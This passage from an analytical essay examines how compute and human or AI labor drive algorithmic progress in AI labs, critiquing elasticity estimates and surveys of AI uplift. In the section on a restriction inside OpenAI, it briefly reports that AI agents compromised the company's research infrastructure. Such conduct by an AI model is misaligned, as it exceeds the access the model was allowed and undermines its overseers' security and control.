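The regression gives each lab its own constant, known as a firm fixed effect, which accounts for any lasting preference for compute-heavy research. The estimate of σ therefore comes only from changes within each lab over time, mostly at DeepMind and OpenAI, which have the longest records.

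The raw-compute version gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab buys six times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute triples relative to its payroll. If a lab with a compute share of 0.67 got a hundred times as much labor and no new chips, its research effort would rise about 20-fold.

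The standard error includes the usual correction for errors that persist within a lab, but that correction is unreliable with only four labs. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the data, using their own judgment of how uncertain each variable was. This raised the standard error to 0.66. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is then about 1.3 to 3.9, and every value in it implies that compute and labor are substitutes.

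### Counting experiments instead of operations

The raw-compute version assumes that an experiment needs the same amount of compute however large a lab's best models are. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow. To allow for this, Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of frontier experiments a lab can afford:

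E = x·K/T

K/T is the number of full-size training runs that the experiment compute would be enough for. The factor x, which is at least 1, represents the benefit of testing at a smaller scale. If results from runs a thousandth of the full size carry over to the largest models, x is 1,000.

A frontier experiment costs pK·T/x. Putting E and its price into the earlier equation gives:

ln(E/L) = σ·ln(γ/(1−γ)) + σ·ln[x·pL/(pK·T)]

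Since ln E equals ln x + ln K − ln T, this rearranges to:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(pL/pK) + (1−σ)·ln T

If x never changes, it only affects the constant. The regression is therefore the same as before except that it also controls for training compute.

This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, since a lab minimizing its costs would not use relatively more of an input when its relative price rises. But the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which researchers and frontier experiments are useful only in a fixed ratio. With simulated data errors, the standard error is 0.42. Two standard errors above the estimate is then about 0.74, which is still below 1, the threshold under which the two inputs are complements.

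### Why the answers differ

An invented example shows how the same facts can produce both results. Over several years, a lab's wages stay the same while the price of compute falls by three quarters. The lab makes its training runs 40 times larger, its experiment compute also grows 40-fold, and its staff grows 2.5-fold.

| Quantity | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of compute | 1 | 0.25 |
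| Training compute | 1 | 40 |
| Experiment compute | 1 | 40 |
| Staff | 1 | 2.5 |
| Experiment compute per person | 1 | 16 |
| Cost of a frontier experiment | 1 | 10 |
| Frontier experiments per person | 1 | 0.4 |

The lab's spending on experiment compute rises tenfold and its payroll rises 2.5-fold, so compute takes a growing share of the budget. If compute means raw operations, the lab buys 16 times as much per person when the price falls by a factor of four, so σ is ln 16/ln 4, or 2. If compute means frontier experiments, the lab runs only 60% fewer per person when their cost rises tenfold, so σ is ln 0.4/ln 0.1, or 0.40.

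The real data follow the same pattern. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that a frontier experiment became more expensive. Labs also spent a rising share of their money on compute. This suggests that compute and labor are substitutes if the relevant price is that of a unit of compute, which fell, and complements if it is that of a frontier experiment, which rose. Ho and Whitfill later summarized the study as showing that the result depends on whether one accounts for the need for frontier-scale experiments.

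Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples, compute prices and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Check | Observations | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
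| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local-wage instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The results change little when 2024, when AI may already have been doing some of the research, is left out, or when the data is limited to DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But in the data from 2020 onward, the raw-compute estimate is less than one standard error above 1, so those years alone cannot show whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements.

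Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, with compute and labor as substitutes in one version and complements in the other. This is wrong for the check that adjusts the compute price, where the raw-compute estimate is 0.89. That is about one standard error below 1, so it fits a Cobb-Douglas function or mild complements much better than strong substitutes.

### Nobody observed experiment compute

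The largest weakness is the measure of experiment compute. The 1:3 ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu call the resulting series the coarsest of their variables. The ratio is probably wrong, since later estimates put final training runs at only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Each lab's constant absorbs the error if the true ratio was the same every year, but both estimates are biased if it changed.

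In the example, suppose that training compute still grew 40-fold but experiment compute grew by some other amount.

| True growth in experiment compute | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 80-fold | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| 40-fold | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 20-fold | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the bottom row, compute spending and payroll grow at the same rate, so compute's share of research spending stays constant and both versions give a σ of 1. Their disagreement therefore depends on a rise in that share, which the study infers from the size of released models and does not observe directly.

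The assumption is a bigger problem in the frontier-experiment version, because it puts training compute on both sides of the equation. If K is always T/3, the left-hand side is ln T − ln L − ln 3. The ln T on the right can fully account for the ln T on the left, which leaves only staff to explain. The estimated σ is then exactly the effect of the relative price on staff, holding training compute constant, with the sign reversed. A σ of −0.10 means that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, staff was about 0.1% larger than training compute alone would predict. This describes hiring and gives no information about how many experiments anyone ran. The repeated variable also helps explain why the regression fits so well, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for raw compute.

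Fixing K/T also means that, if x stayed constant, each lab could run the same number of frontier experiments every year for a decade. If σ were zero, each researcher would need a fixed number of experiments, so hiring more researchers would have been pointless. A lab minimizing its costs would therefore have kept its staff constant, but the labs hired rapidly.

The regression can produce such a result because it estimates the coefficient on ln T freely, whereas the model requires that coefficient to equal 1−σ. If Whitfill and Wu had imposed this restriction, the estimate would almost certainly have been positive, since headcount and the cost of a frontier experiment both rose over time. In the example, where the restriction holds, σ is 0.40. Compute and labor are still complements at that value, but a lab gains something from extra staff, whereas it may gain nothing if σ is zero. Whitfill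 and Wu acknowledge that assuming a constant ratio could make the frontier-experiment estimate badly wrong.

### Missing spending

Whitfill and Wu first published the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers raised several objections. Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out that the list of notable models leads to large underestimates of compute. The study's method implies that OpenAI used about 1.3×10^25 operations for research in 2023 and 2024 combined, which would have cost around $30 million. OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Josh You also noted that the company's $3 billion of "training" compute would have paid for about 50 models the size of GPT-4.

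Whitfill and Wu answered with algebra. If the true amount of experiment compute is q times the estimate, the regression equation becomes:

ln(K/L) = constant − ln q + σ·ln(pL/pK)

The slope is still σ as long as q is unrelated to the relative price, so a constant 30-fold error does not change it. But Whitfill accepted that the gap should make people less confident in the estimates.

The reply is correct, but its condition is unlikely to hold. Compute became cheaper nearly every year, so any steady trend in q would be correlated with the relative price. There is reason to expect such a trend because labs have become more secretive about their training compute since 2024, and they now train models they never release and generate large amounts of synthetic data. If q grew over the decade, true compute per researcher rose faster than it did in the data, and the raw-compute version underestimates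 σ. If q shrank, it overestimates σ.

The price data may also be inaccurate. Kwa noted on the forum that lab employees get most of their pay in stock, which had become hundreds of times more valuable since 2017, and that deals such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic may not reflect market prices for compute. If salary was a shrinking share of total pay, wages rose faster than the study's estimates. In that case, or if hiring costs rose or bulk discounts on chips grew, labor became more expensive relative to compute than in the data, and the raw-compute version overestimates σ.

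These errors would have to be very large for compute and labor to be complements. σ would fall from 2.58 to 1 only if the logarithm of the relative price had risen about 2.6 times as fast as measured. In the example, where σ is 2, it would fall to 1 only if wages had risen 16-fold relative to the price of compute instead of fourfold.

### A shared trend and the local-wage instrument

The price of compute fell for all four labs at the same time, and they all scaled up. In a regression with firm fixed effects, the estimate of σ mostly reflects these two trends. It is close to the growth rate of compute per employee divided by the growth rate of the relative price, so it can include the effect of anything else that pushed labs toward compute over the same decade. For instance, labs learned that larger models were reliably better, and investors became willing to fund them. Either change could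 have raised compute per employee even if chip prices had stayed the same.

Economists often deal with shared trends by adding year effects, a separate constant for each year that removes whatever affected all firms at once. Whitfill and Wu report no such regression, and they might not have learned much from one. It would remove the common fall in chip prices and leave only differences between labs in wages and cloud rental rates, and much of that data is guesswork. Two of the four labs also have only two or three years of data.

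Instead, they tried using local wages for skilled workers, adjusted for exchange rates, as an instrument. They worried that advances in AI research could both raise wages, by making researchers more valuable, and help each researcher use more compute. Wages and compute per researcher would then rise together without any substitution. To avoid this, they used only the part of the relative price that they could predict from the instrument. The idea is that a rise in pay across London makes DeepMind's researchers more expensive for reasons unrelated to AI research.

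The estimates hardly changed, moving to 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for frontier experiments, both within about one standard error of the originals. The first-stage F statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts the relative price, was 125 for raw compute and 9.9 for frontier experiments. By a common rule of thumb, an instrument is weak if this statistic is below 10, so the frontier-experiment result is borderline.

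The high F statistic for raw compute is less reassuring than it looks, because local wages could predict the relative price well simply by rising while chip prices fell. The relative price changed mainly because chips became cheaper, which local wages did not cause.

The instrument also requires an exclusion assumption, that local wages affect compute per researcher only through the relative price. Whitfill and Wu argue that wage trends in one city are unlikely to change how a global AI company does research in a short period. But the data cover eleven years, during which local wages rose alongside AI funding and the size of training runs, so the estimated effect of wages would include some of the effect of those trends. The assumption is especially doubtful in San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, where a boom in technology investment can raise pay for skilled workers and also give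 labs more money for chips. Whitfill and Wu wrote that they were still looking for better instruments.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Another objection on the forum was that if better algorithms let a lab reach the same capability with half the compute, they may also let it run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The effective price of experiment compute would then be pK/A, where A is algorithmic efficiency, and it would have fallen much faster than the rental price.

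Whitfill and Wu agreed that this would make their raw-compute estimate wrong. They assumed that efficiency, A, doubled every eight months, replaced pK with pK/A in the regression, and got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. The paper reports the same values for its check with an adjusted compute price, so this is presumably the same calculation. The frontier-experiment version doesn't need this correction, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs by the same proportion, so A cancels out of K/T.

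However, the equation they posted on the forum adjusts only the price. If a chip does A times as much research, the quantity of compute also has to be A times as large, so the correct equation is:

ln(AK/L) = constant + σ·ln(A·pL/pK)

The posted equation has K/L on the left instead of AK/L. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold in the example. The effective relative price then rose 40-fold and effective compute per person rose 160-fold, so σ is ln 160/ln 40, or about 1.4. Leaving A out of the quantity gives ln 16/ln 40, or 0.75, which would wrongly imply that compute and labor are complements rather than substitutes.

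The same correction would probably bring Whitfill and Wu's estimate to roughly 1.5. This calculation assumes that prices and quantities followed steady trends, and it uses the two published estimates, 2.58 and 0.89, to work out how fast they grew. Under steady trends, fully adjusting for efficiency moves σ closer to 1 but cannot move it past 1, because the adjustment leaves the lab's spending unchanged. If compute became cheaper and its share of the budget rose, σ stays above 1 however fast efficiency grew. The 0.89 estimate is therefore weak evidence that compute and labor are complements, though the objection behind it does make it less likely that they are strong substitutes.

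Whether to adjust for better algorithms depends on the experiment. Some experiments need a model with a certain level of capability, such as one good enough to improve through reinforcement learning on hard problems, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level. They don't help when researchers need a run of a certain size to test whether a method still works at that scale.

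### Does experiment size have to grow with model size?

Whitfill and Wu said when they posted the study that, if they had to choose, they would choose the frontier-experiment version, and that compute could therefore be a major bottleneck. They argued that if the raw-compute version were correct, controlling for training compute should not change the coefficient on the relative price, but it changed from 2.58 to −0.10. They added that this reasoning was far from airtight, because if both versions are wrong, an extra control can make the bias worse. The test is weaker still because the constant ratio of K to T builds training compute into the left-hand side, so the control would absorb much of the trend even if experiments never needed to grow.

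The later paper states no preference. It keeps the argument about the control but also says that the raw-compute version has relatively better data. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive. They named data quality as one weakness and said nobody knows whether larger training runs increase the need for experiment compute. Tadepalli cites the study for estimates of how well compute can replace research labor and for the possibility that experiment compute strongly complements labor. The elasticity of 0.61 in Tadepalli's own model describes how easily one research task can replace another, so it is not a competing estimate of σ.

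The frontier-experiment version assumes that the compute needed for a useful experiment grows in proportion to the largest training runs. This would be too pessimistic if researchers got better at predicting large runs from small ones, because x, the ratio of the largest runs' compute to a useful experiment's compute, would then rise over time. If x rose as fast as training compute, an experiment would always need the same amount of compute, and the frontier-experiment version would become the raw-compute version.

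The truth could lie between these extremes, but σ might not lie between the two estimates. Suppose the compute needed for each experiment in the example grew 6.3-fold, the square root of the growth in training compute. Each experiment would then cost 1.6 times as much as at the start, yet the lab would run 2.5 times as many per person. No possible value of σ can explain why a lab with unchanged wages and technology would buy more experiments per person after they became more expensive. Something other than prices, such as a discovery that made experiments more valuable, must have increased the lab's demand for compute, and the regression cannot measure it.

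## Has either input ever moved without the other?

Chip prices fell for every lab at once, while the labs were also growing for other reasons. A change in only one input would provide a clearer test. Possible sources of such a test include differences between research projects, export controls on chips, and the recent spread of AI research assistants.

### Comparing papers from the same year

Research groups that work at the same time can have very different amounts of compute and talent. Comparing their results controls for anything that affected the whole field that year. But the comparison is valid only if a group's compute is unrelated to advantages that the analyst can't see, such as better ideas or more skilled staff.

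Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, made this comparison for computer vision. They collected 151 models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. The papers reported results on ImageNet, where a model classifies photographs, or MS COCO, where it locates objects in them. In the notation used here, the equation they estimated is:

ln g = constant for the year + λεK·ln K + λ(1−εK)·ln L + error

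Here g is how much a paper improved on the baseline models of its time, measured as the change in the log odds of a correct answer. For example, a model that raises accuracy from 75% to 80% raises the odds from 3 to 4, so g is ln(4/3), or 0.29. The constant for each year represents the existing knowledge that everyone could build on.

The study measures compute by the operations in each model's final training run. To measure labor, Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from data about its authors. The network had to compress the author data into a single number, which the study treats as the team's human capital. On papers outside the training data, this number accounted for more than 55% of the variation in the outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures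 such as past citations.

The table gives the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is compute's share of the two elasticities, which corresponds to εK.

| Task | Models | Elasticity to compute | Elasticity to human capital | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.246 (0.086) | 0.31 |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.352 (0.165) | 0.41 |
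| Both | 136 | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.278 (0.088) | 0.34 |

Adding a time trend widens the range of shares to 0.29 to 0.44. The estimates changed little when Besiroglu and colleagues left out random groups of three to five models, or used periods of 6 or 18 months instead of a year. They concluded that deep learning relies more on capital than most American research does, since capital usually accounts for less than 20% of research spending in science and engineering.

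Compute's share, 0.34, is still only about half of the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's budget. With their growth rates, a share of 0.34 gives a return to research of 1.09 and a return to labor alone of 0.72, more than twice the return to labor with the budget's share.

Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, by adding the squared term from Kmenta's approximation. They bootstrapped the estimate, repeating it on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The estimates clustered tightly around 1, and slightly above it for the tasks with the most data. This supports the Cobb-Douglas function.

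The data are better than a lab's history for estimating σ, because training compute varied more than 10,000-fold between papers. But Kmenta's approximation is inaccurate over such a wide range. The estimate also depends on the units unless σ is exactly 1, because the squared term measures the numerical gap between the two inputs, and human capital has no natural unit.

### What the vision study measured

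The study's largest problem is that it measures accuracy rather than algorithmic efficiency. If a team trains a standard design with ten times the compute and gets better results, the whole gain counts as new technology. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training compute explains 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet. The elasticity of 0.145 therefore includes the direct benefit of larger training runs, and may be weak evidence of the benefit of running more experiments.

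Even if final training compute were a good stand-in for all the compute behind a paper, the study's outcome would still not measure algorithmic progress. To measure that, the study would have had to compare how much compute each paper's method needed to reach the same accuracy.

The estimates could also be biased if stronger researchers join teams with more compute. The human capital measure is meant to control for this, but it can't capture every skill. Suppose unmeasured skill rises by 0.15% for each 1% increase in a team's compute, and 1% more skill speeds up progress by 0.3%. The regression would then overstate compute's elasticity by 0.045, almost a third of the pooled estimate.

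The study can also understate compute's contribution. Besiroglu and colleagues' data on authors include the funding and ranking of their institutions. A well-funded department can buy more chips, so the human capital measure may include some of compute's effect. Random errors in the compute estimates would also lower compute's estimated elasticity. But the study left out papers that didn't report enough about their compute. Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that the remaining papers used more compute, and used it more efficiently, which would raise the estimated elasticity.

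### How much compute did published ideas need?

Another approach is to check how many chips the inventors of successful ideas had. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and, where the paper gave enough detail, recorded the speed of the hardware.

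The original transformer paper used about 4×10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements required almost no computation. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a full model to check that they worked. But some still required a lot of hardware. The researchers who developed ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, had the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100s, for example.

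About half of the improvements would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. Groups with little compute can evidently make useful discoveries, but this doesn't show how much more they would discover with extra chips. Suppose a thousand small groups produced half of these improvements and ten large labs produced the other half. The average large lab would then have produced a hundred times as many as the average small group. To estimate the contribution of compute, an analyst would also need to know how many groups of each size were trying, how many people they had, and how often they failed.

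Barnett acknowledges that the catalogue leaves out failed experiments, many later tests at larger scale, and the work of closed labs. The catalogue also counts all improvements equally, but Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain they could explain to a single change, the switch to transformers. Half of the improvements could therefore account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

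The catalogue is more informative about whether experiments have to grow with training runs, the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. Among improvements that used significant compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. That is much faster than the 1.3-fold annual growth in computing power per dollar, but slower than the 4.1-fold growth in training compute that Gundlach and colleagues used. Experiments therefore grew roughly as the two-thirds power of training compute. These figures describe the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed.

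Comparisons between groups become less informative as ideas spread. Suppose a lab with many chips publishes a better method every year, and a university group with few chips adopts each one immediately. Both groups' models become more efficient at the same rate, so an analyst might conclude chips make no difference, even though the university's progress depends on the lab's experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by crediting each paper only with its improvement over a baseline. But they assume all groups start with the same knowledge. If a lab keeps some of its methods secret, they attribute the resulting advantage to the lab's human capital.

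### Export controls on chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the rules to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. The restriction looks like a natural experiment, since the American government imposed it on Chinese labs.

An analyst could compare how progress changed at Chinese labs after the chip export controls with how it changed at similar labs elsewhere. The difference would measure the effect of compute if the controls reduced Chinese labs' experiments without changing their staff, funding or access to ideas, and if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

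Even under these conditions, the effect would be hard to measure. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the controls leave a lab with half the experiment compute it would have had. If efficiency would otherwise have tripled in a year, it would instead rise about 2.3-fold if compute's elasticity is 0.67 and about 2.6-fold if it is 0.33. An analyst would have to distinguish between these two rates, but Ho's 80% range for the whole field runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

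The size of the cut in compute is also uncertain. Chinese companies could stockpile chips before the rules took effect, buy the slower versions for another year, and rent restricted chips in data centers abroad. An estimate based on chip exports to China would therefore overstate the cut. If a lab really had half the compute it would otherwise have had, but export data suggested a quarter, the analyst would estimate only half of compute's true effect.

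Measured efficiency might not fall even if research slowed. MIRI's high estimates are for catching up with existing models, which a lab can do partly by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). If the controls pushed a lab from the frontier to just behind it, its measured efficiency could grow faster.

Scarce compute may also change the direction of research. Barnett expects researchers with limited compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods that suit smaller models. The controls would then have changed both how much research a lab did and what kind.

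It is difficult to compare progress before and after the first controls because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after they began, and labs in both countries then put far more money and people into language models. DeepSeek, the obvious lab to study, was founded in 2023, so it has no record from before the controls. It also drew heavily on outside research. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 improvements that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and even this may overstate its contribution because developers tend to cite their own work.

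Barnett argues that the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries because those countries already have enough hardware to develop the kind of innovations in the catalogue. The argument is based on the compute used to develop published ideas and does not use data on how Chinese labs progressed under the controls. It may also become less accurate over time, because the typical improvement in 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s if past trends continue.

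### A restriction inside OpenAI

A sudden restriction on compute within one lab avoids some of these problems, because the same people keep working with the same knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes two such restrictions. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to new security rules.

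This episode changed compute much faster than any lab could change its staff. But researchers also had to rebuild their workflows, which left less labor for research. Much of the remaining computation on OpenAI's newest model, Astra, tested the security changes instead of new algorithms. OpenAI published no measure of algorithmic progress for these weeks, and a few weeks may be too short for lost experiments to affect such a measure.

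On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems because of evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by about 2%.

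The second restriction therefore moved compute between projects without removing much from the lab. An analyst who looked only at the Astra team would see a large cut in compute, but some of its researchers may have moved to other models along with the chips. To learn anything from such a restriction, the analyst would have to track researchers as well as chips, or study the whole lab.

### AI systems as added labor

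AI agents could provide the opposite kind of evidence, an increase in labor without a matching increase in experiment compute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a 100-fold rise over six months in the share of research compute used for coding inference. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started below 1%. Internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), rose only about 22-fold.

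The difference between these figures shows how hard it is to measure AI labor. If OpenAI's total research compute didn't shrink, its inference compute for coding grew at least 100-fold. Either each token required several times as much compute as before, or the two figures cover different uses. OpenAI says the figures don't measure research progress.

A third measure is working time. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a researcher's, the lab would have about four times the labor of its human staff, and if it were worth a tenth as much, the lab would have about 30% more labor than its staff provides.

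### How much more do researchers produce?

Economists call the amount AI adds to researchers' work uplift, and surveys estimate it by asking researchers directly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers between February and April 2026. Across three questions, their median estimates of the value of their work with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. Their median estimate of their speed with AI was 3 times their speed without it.

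For modeling research, the value of an AI agent's help is a more suitable measure than the time it saves. A researcher with an agent might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise take a week, but would not have built it without the agent. Counting the whole week as time saved would exaggerate the agent's contribution to research.

Anthropic's staff reported a higher gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate was a fourfold gain on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Its staff may gain more than other technical workers because they had early access to a stronger model, but respondents also estimated output rather than value.

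Self-reports can be badly wrong. In an early 2025 METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest answers of any group in the 2026 survey. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

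Repeating the experiment has become difficult. METR (2026) found that more developers were refusing to do half of their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore excludes many of the people and tasks that AI is likely to help most, so it may underestimate uplift.

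Researchers can estimate productivity from records of completed work instead of asking people how productive they feel. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The share of contributors' working days that produced more than 24 hours of work by this estimate rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats the estimated hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else. The estimates also varied between models, and for a typical change the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

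METR (2026) applied a similar method to seven of its technical staff and found that their AI-assisted tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI. These estimates are also a soft upper limit on uplift, partly because they cover only tasks that people chose to do with an agent.

### From code to research

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if researchers originally spent half their time coding, a Cobb-Douglas combination of coding and other work gives a research output uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

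The result hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other research work. If they are complements, researchers spend less time coding as AI speeds it up, so producing eight times the code requires a speedup of much more than eightfold. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. Raising this elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 2 changes the estimated uplift only from 2.75 to 2.91. (This elasticity describes two kinds of human work and is separate from σ, which describes compute and labor.)

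Kwa's estimate depends more on the quality of the code. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and to about 2 if AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same functionality. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, and that AI helps only with coding.

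Kwa converts uplift into faster progress using elasticities of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumed these values, though labor's elasticity is what an analyst would want to estimate. With these elasticities, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77. If labor's elasticity were 0.33, as OpenAI's budget suggests, the factor would be 1.4.

The analyst could instead reverse the calculation and estimate the elasticity of progress to labor, λ(1−εK), from separate measurements of uplift and the resulting change in progress. If progress became 40% faster while experiment compute stayed constant, the elasticity would be ln 1.4 divided by the logarithm of uplift. That is 1.0 for an uplift of 1.4, 0.49 for an uplift of 2, and 0.24 for an uplift of 4. The surveys' uplift estimates therefore vary too widely to determine labor's contribution, even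 if progress were measured perfectly.

### AI labor and experiment compute

OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but noted that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025. The increase in experiments could come from better agents, more compute, or both.

Effective labor (human staff multiplied by the uplift from AI) may now be growing faster than compute, which would reverse the pattern of recent years. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The table combines this change with Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for staff and compute. The last row replaces the March 2026 estimate with the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's poll.

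| Change in uplift over a year | Growth in effective labor | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3-fold | 3.7-fold |
| From 1.3 to 2 | 3.5-fold | 3.7-fold |
| From 1.3 to 4 | 7.1-fold | 3.7-fold |

In the middle row, AI makes identification harder, because effective labor and compute grow at almost the same rate. In the bottom row, the two inputs move apart much faster than they did before AI agents. Uplift determines which row is closest to a real lab, and the surveys measure it poorly.

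Sudden improvements in AI models could be more useful than annual averages for separating the two inputs. Kwa notes that code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when staff were using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Headcount and chip supplies probably changed much less in those three months. If algorithmic progress sped up soon afterwards by more than the growth in chips could explain, that would be evidence of labor's contribution. To test this, an analyst would need a quarterly measure of progress and would have to allow for the delay between writing code and finding a better algorithm.

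The new model is also a product of the lab's earlier research, so an algorithmic breakthrough gives the lab a better model and therefore better research assistance. Labor then rises because progress was fast, and a regression can conflate the effect of labor on progress with the reverse effect.

Cunningham and colleagues describe this dependence with a simple formula, rewritten here to avoid symbols already in use:

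AI labor = I·C^q

I is the inference compute that runs the agents, C is the capability of the model, and q measures how much a better model adds compared with running more copies. Their estimates of q and of how capability rises with algorithmic efficiency imply that doubling efficiency makes the same inference compute worth two to four times as much labor. The estimates of q rely on studies of much older models, so this range is very rough.

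An analyst who measured AI labor by inference compute alone would attribute the improvement in the agents' quality to algorithmic efficiency. If λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, the compute elasticity is 0.67 and AI does all the research labor, the coefficient on ln A should be −0.4, since ideas become harder to find. But the regression would give a value between about −0.2 and 0, and the analyst might conclude that ideas were hardly getting harder to find.

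Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. A lab that moves 10% of its research compute from experiments to agents gets more labor but fewer experiments. If it buys enough new chips for both, AI labor and experiment compute rise together. In either case, the lab chooses the split partly based on how useful it expects the agents to be, so the simultaneity problem remains.

Isolating the effect of AI labor would require the amount used to change for a reason unrelated to the lab's progress or its supply of chips. An outage that stopped coding agents for several weeks while experiments continued might qualify, although researchers would probably postpone some of their work until the agents were working again. A lab could also create this variation by randomly assigning teams different budgets for agents and experiments.

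## What do AI researchers say each input is worth?

Few events have changed a lab's compute without also changing its staff, so forecasters often ask people to imagine such a change. For example, they ask how much research would slow down with a tenth of the chips, or speed up with unlimited programmers. They then choose parameters that match the answers. This method can cover mixes of compute and labor that no lab has had, but that also means nobody can check the answers.

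### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed example is the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's earlier timelines model treated labor as the only input to algorithmic progress. The new model combines experiment compute with coding labor, which includes the work of AI coding systems, to get what it calls experiment throughput. In the notation used here:

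X = [γ(K^m)^ρ + (1−γ)(L^n)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is a CES function with an extra exponent on each input. The exponent on compute, m, is 0.65 by default. The exponent on labor, n, is about 0.5, so a hundred times as many coders count as only ten times the labor, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which makes compute and labor mild complements.

Research effort is throughput multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the law of motion, λ is 1 because m and n already account for diminishing returns.

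Because ρ is negative, adding coders helps only up to a limit set by the supply of compute. Taste is outside the CES function and multiplies the value of every experiment, so improving it has no such limit. The model therefore assumes that better taste can make up for scarce compute much better than extra coders can.

### How answers become parameters

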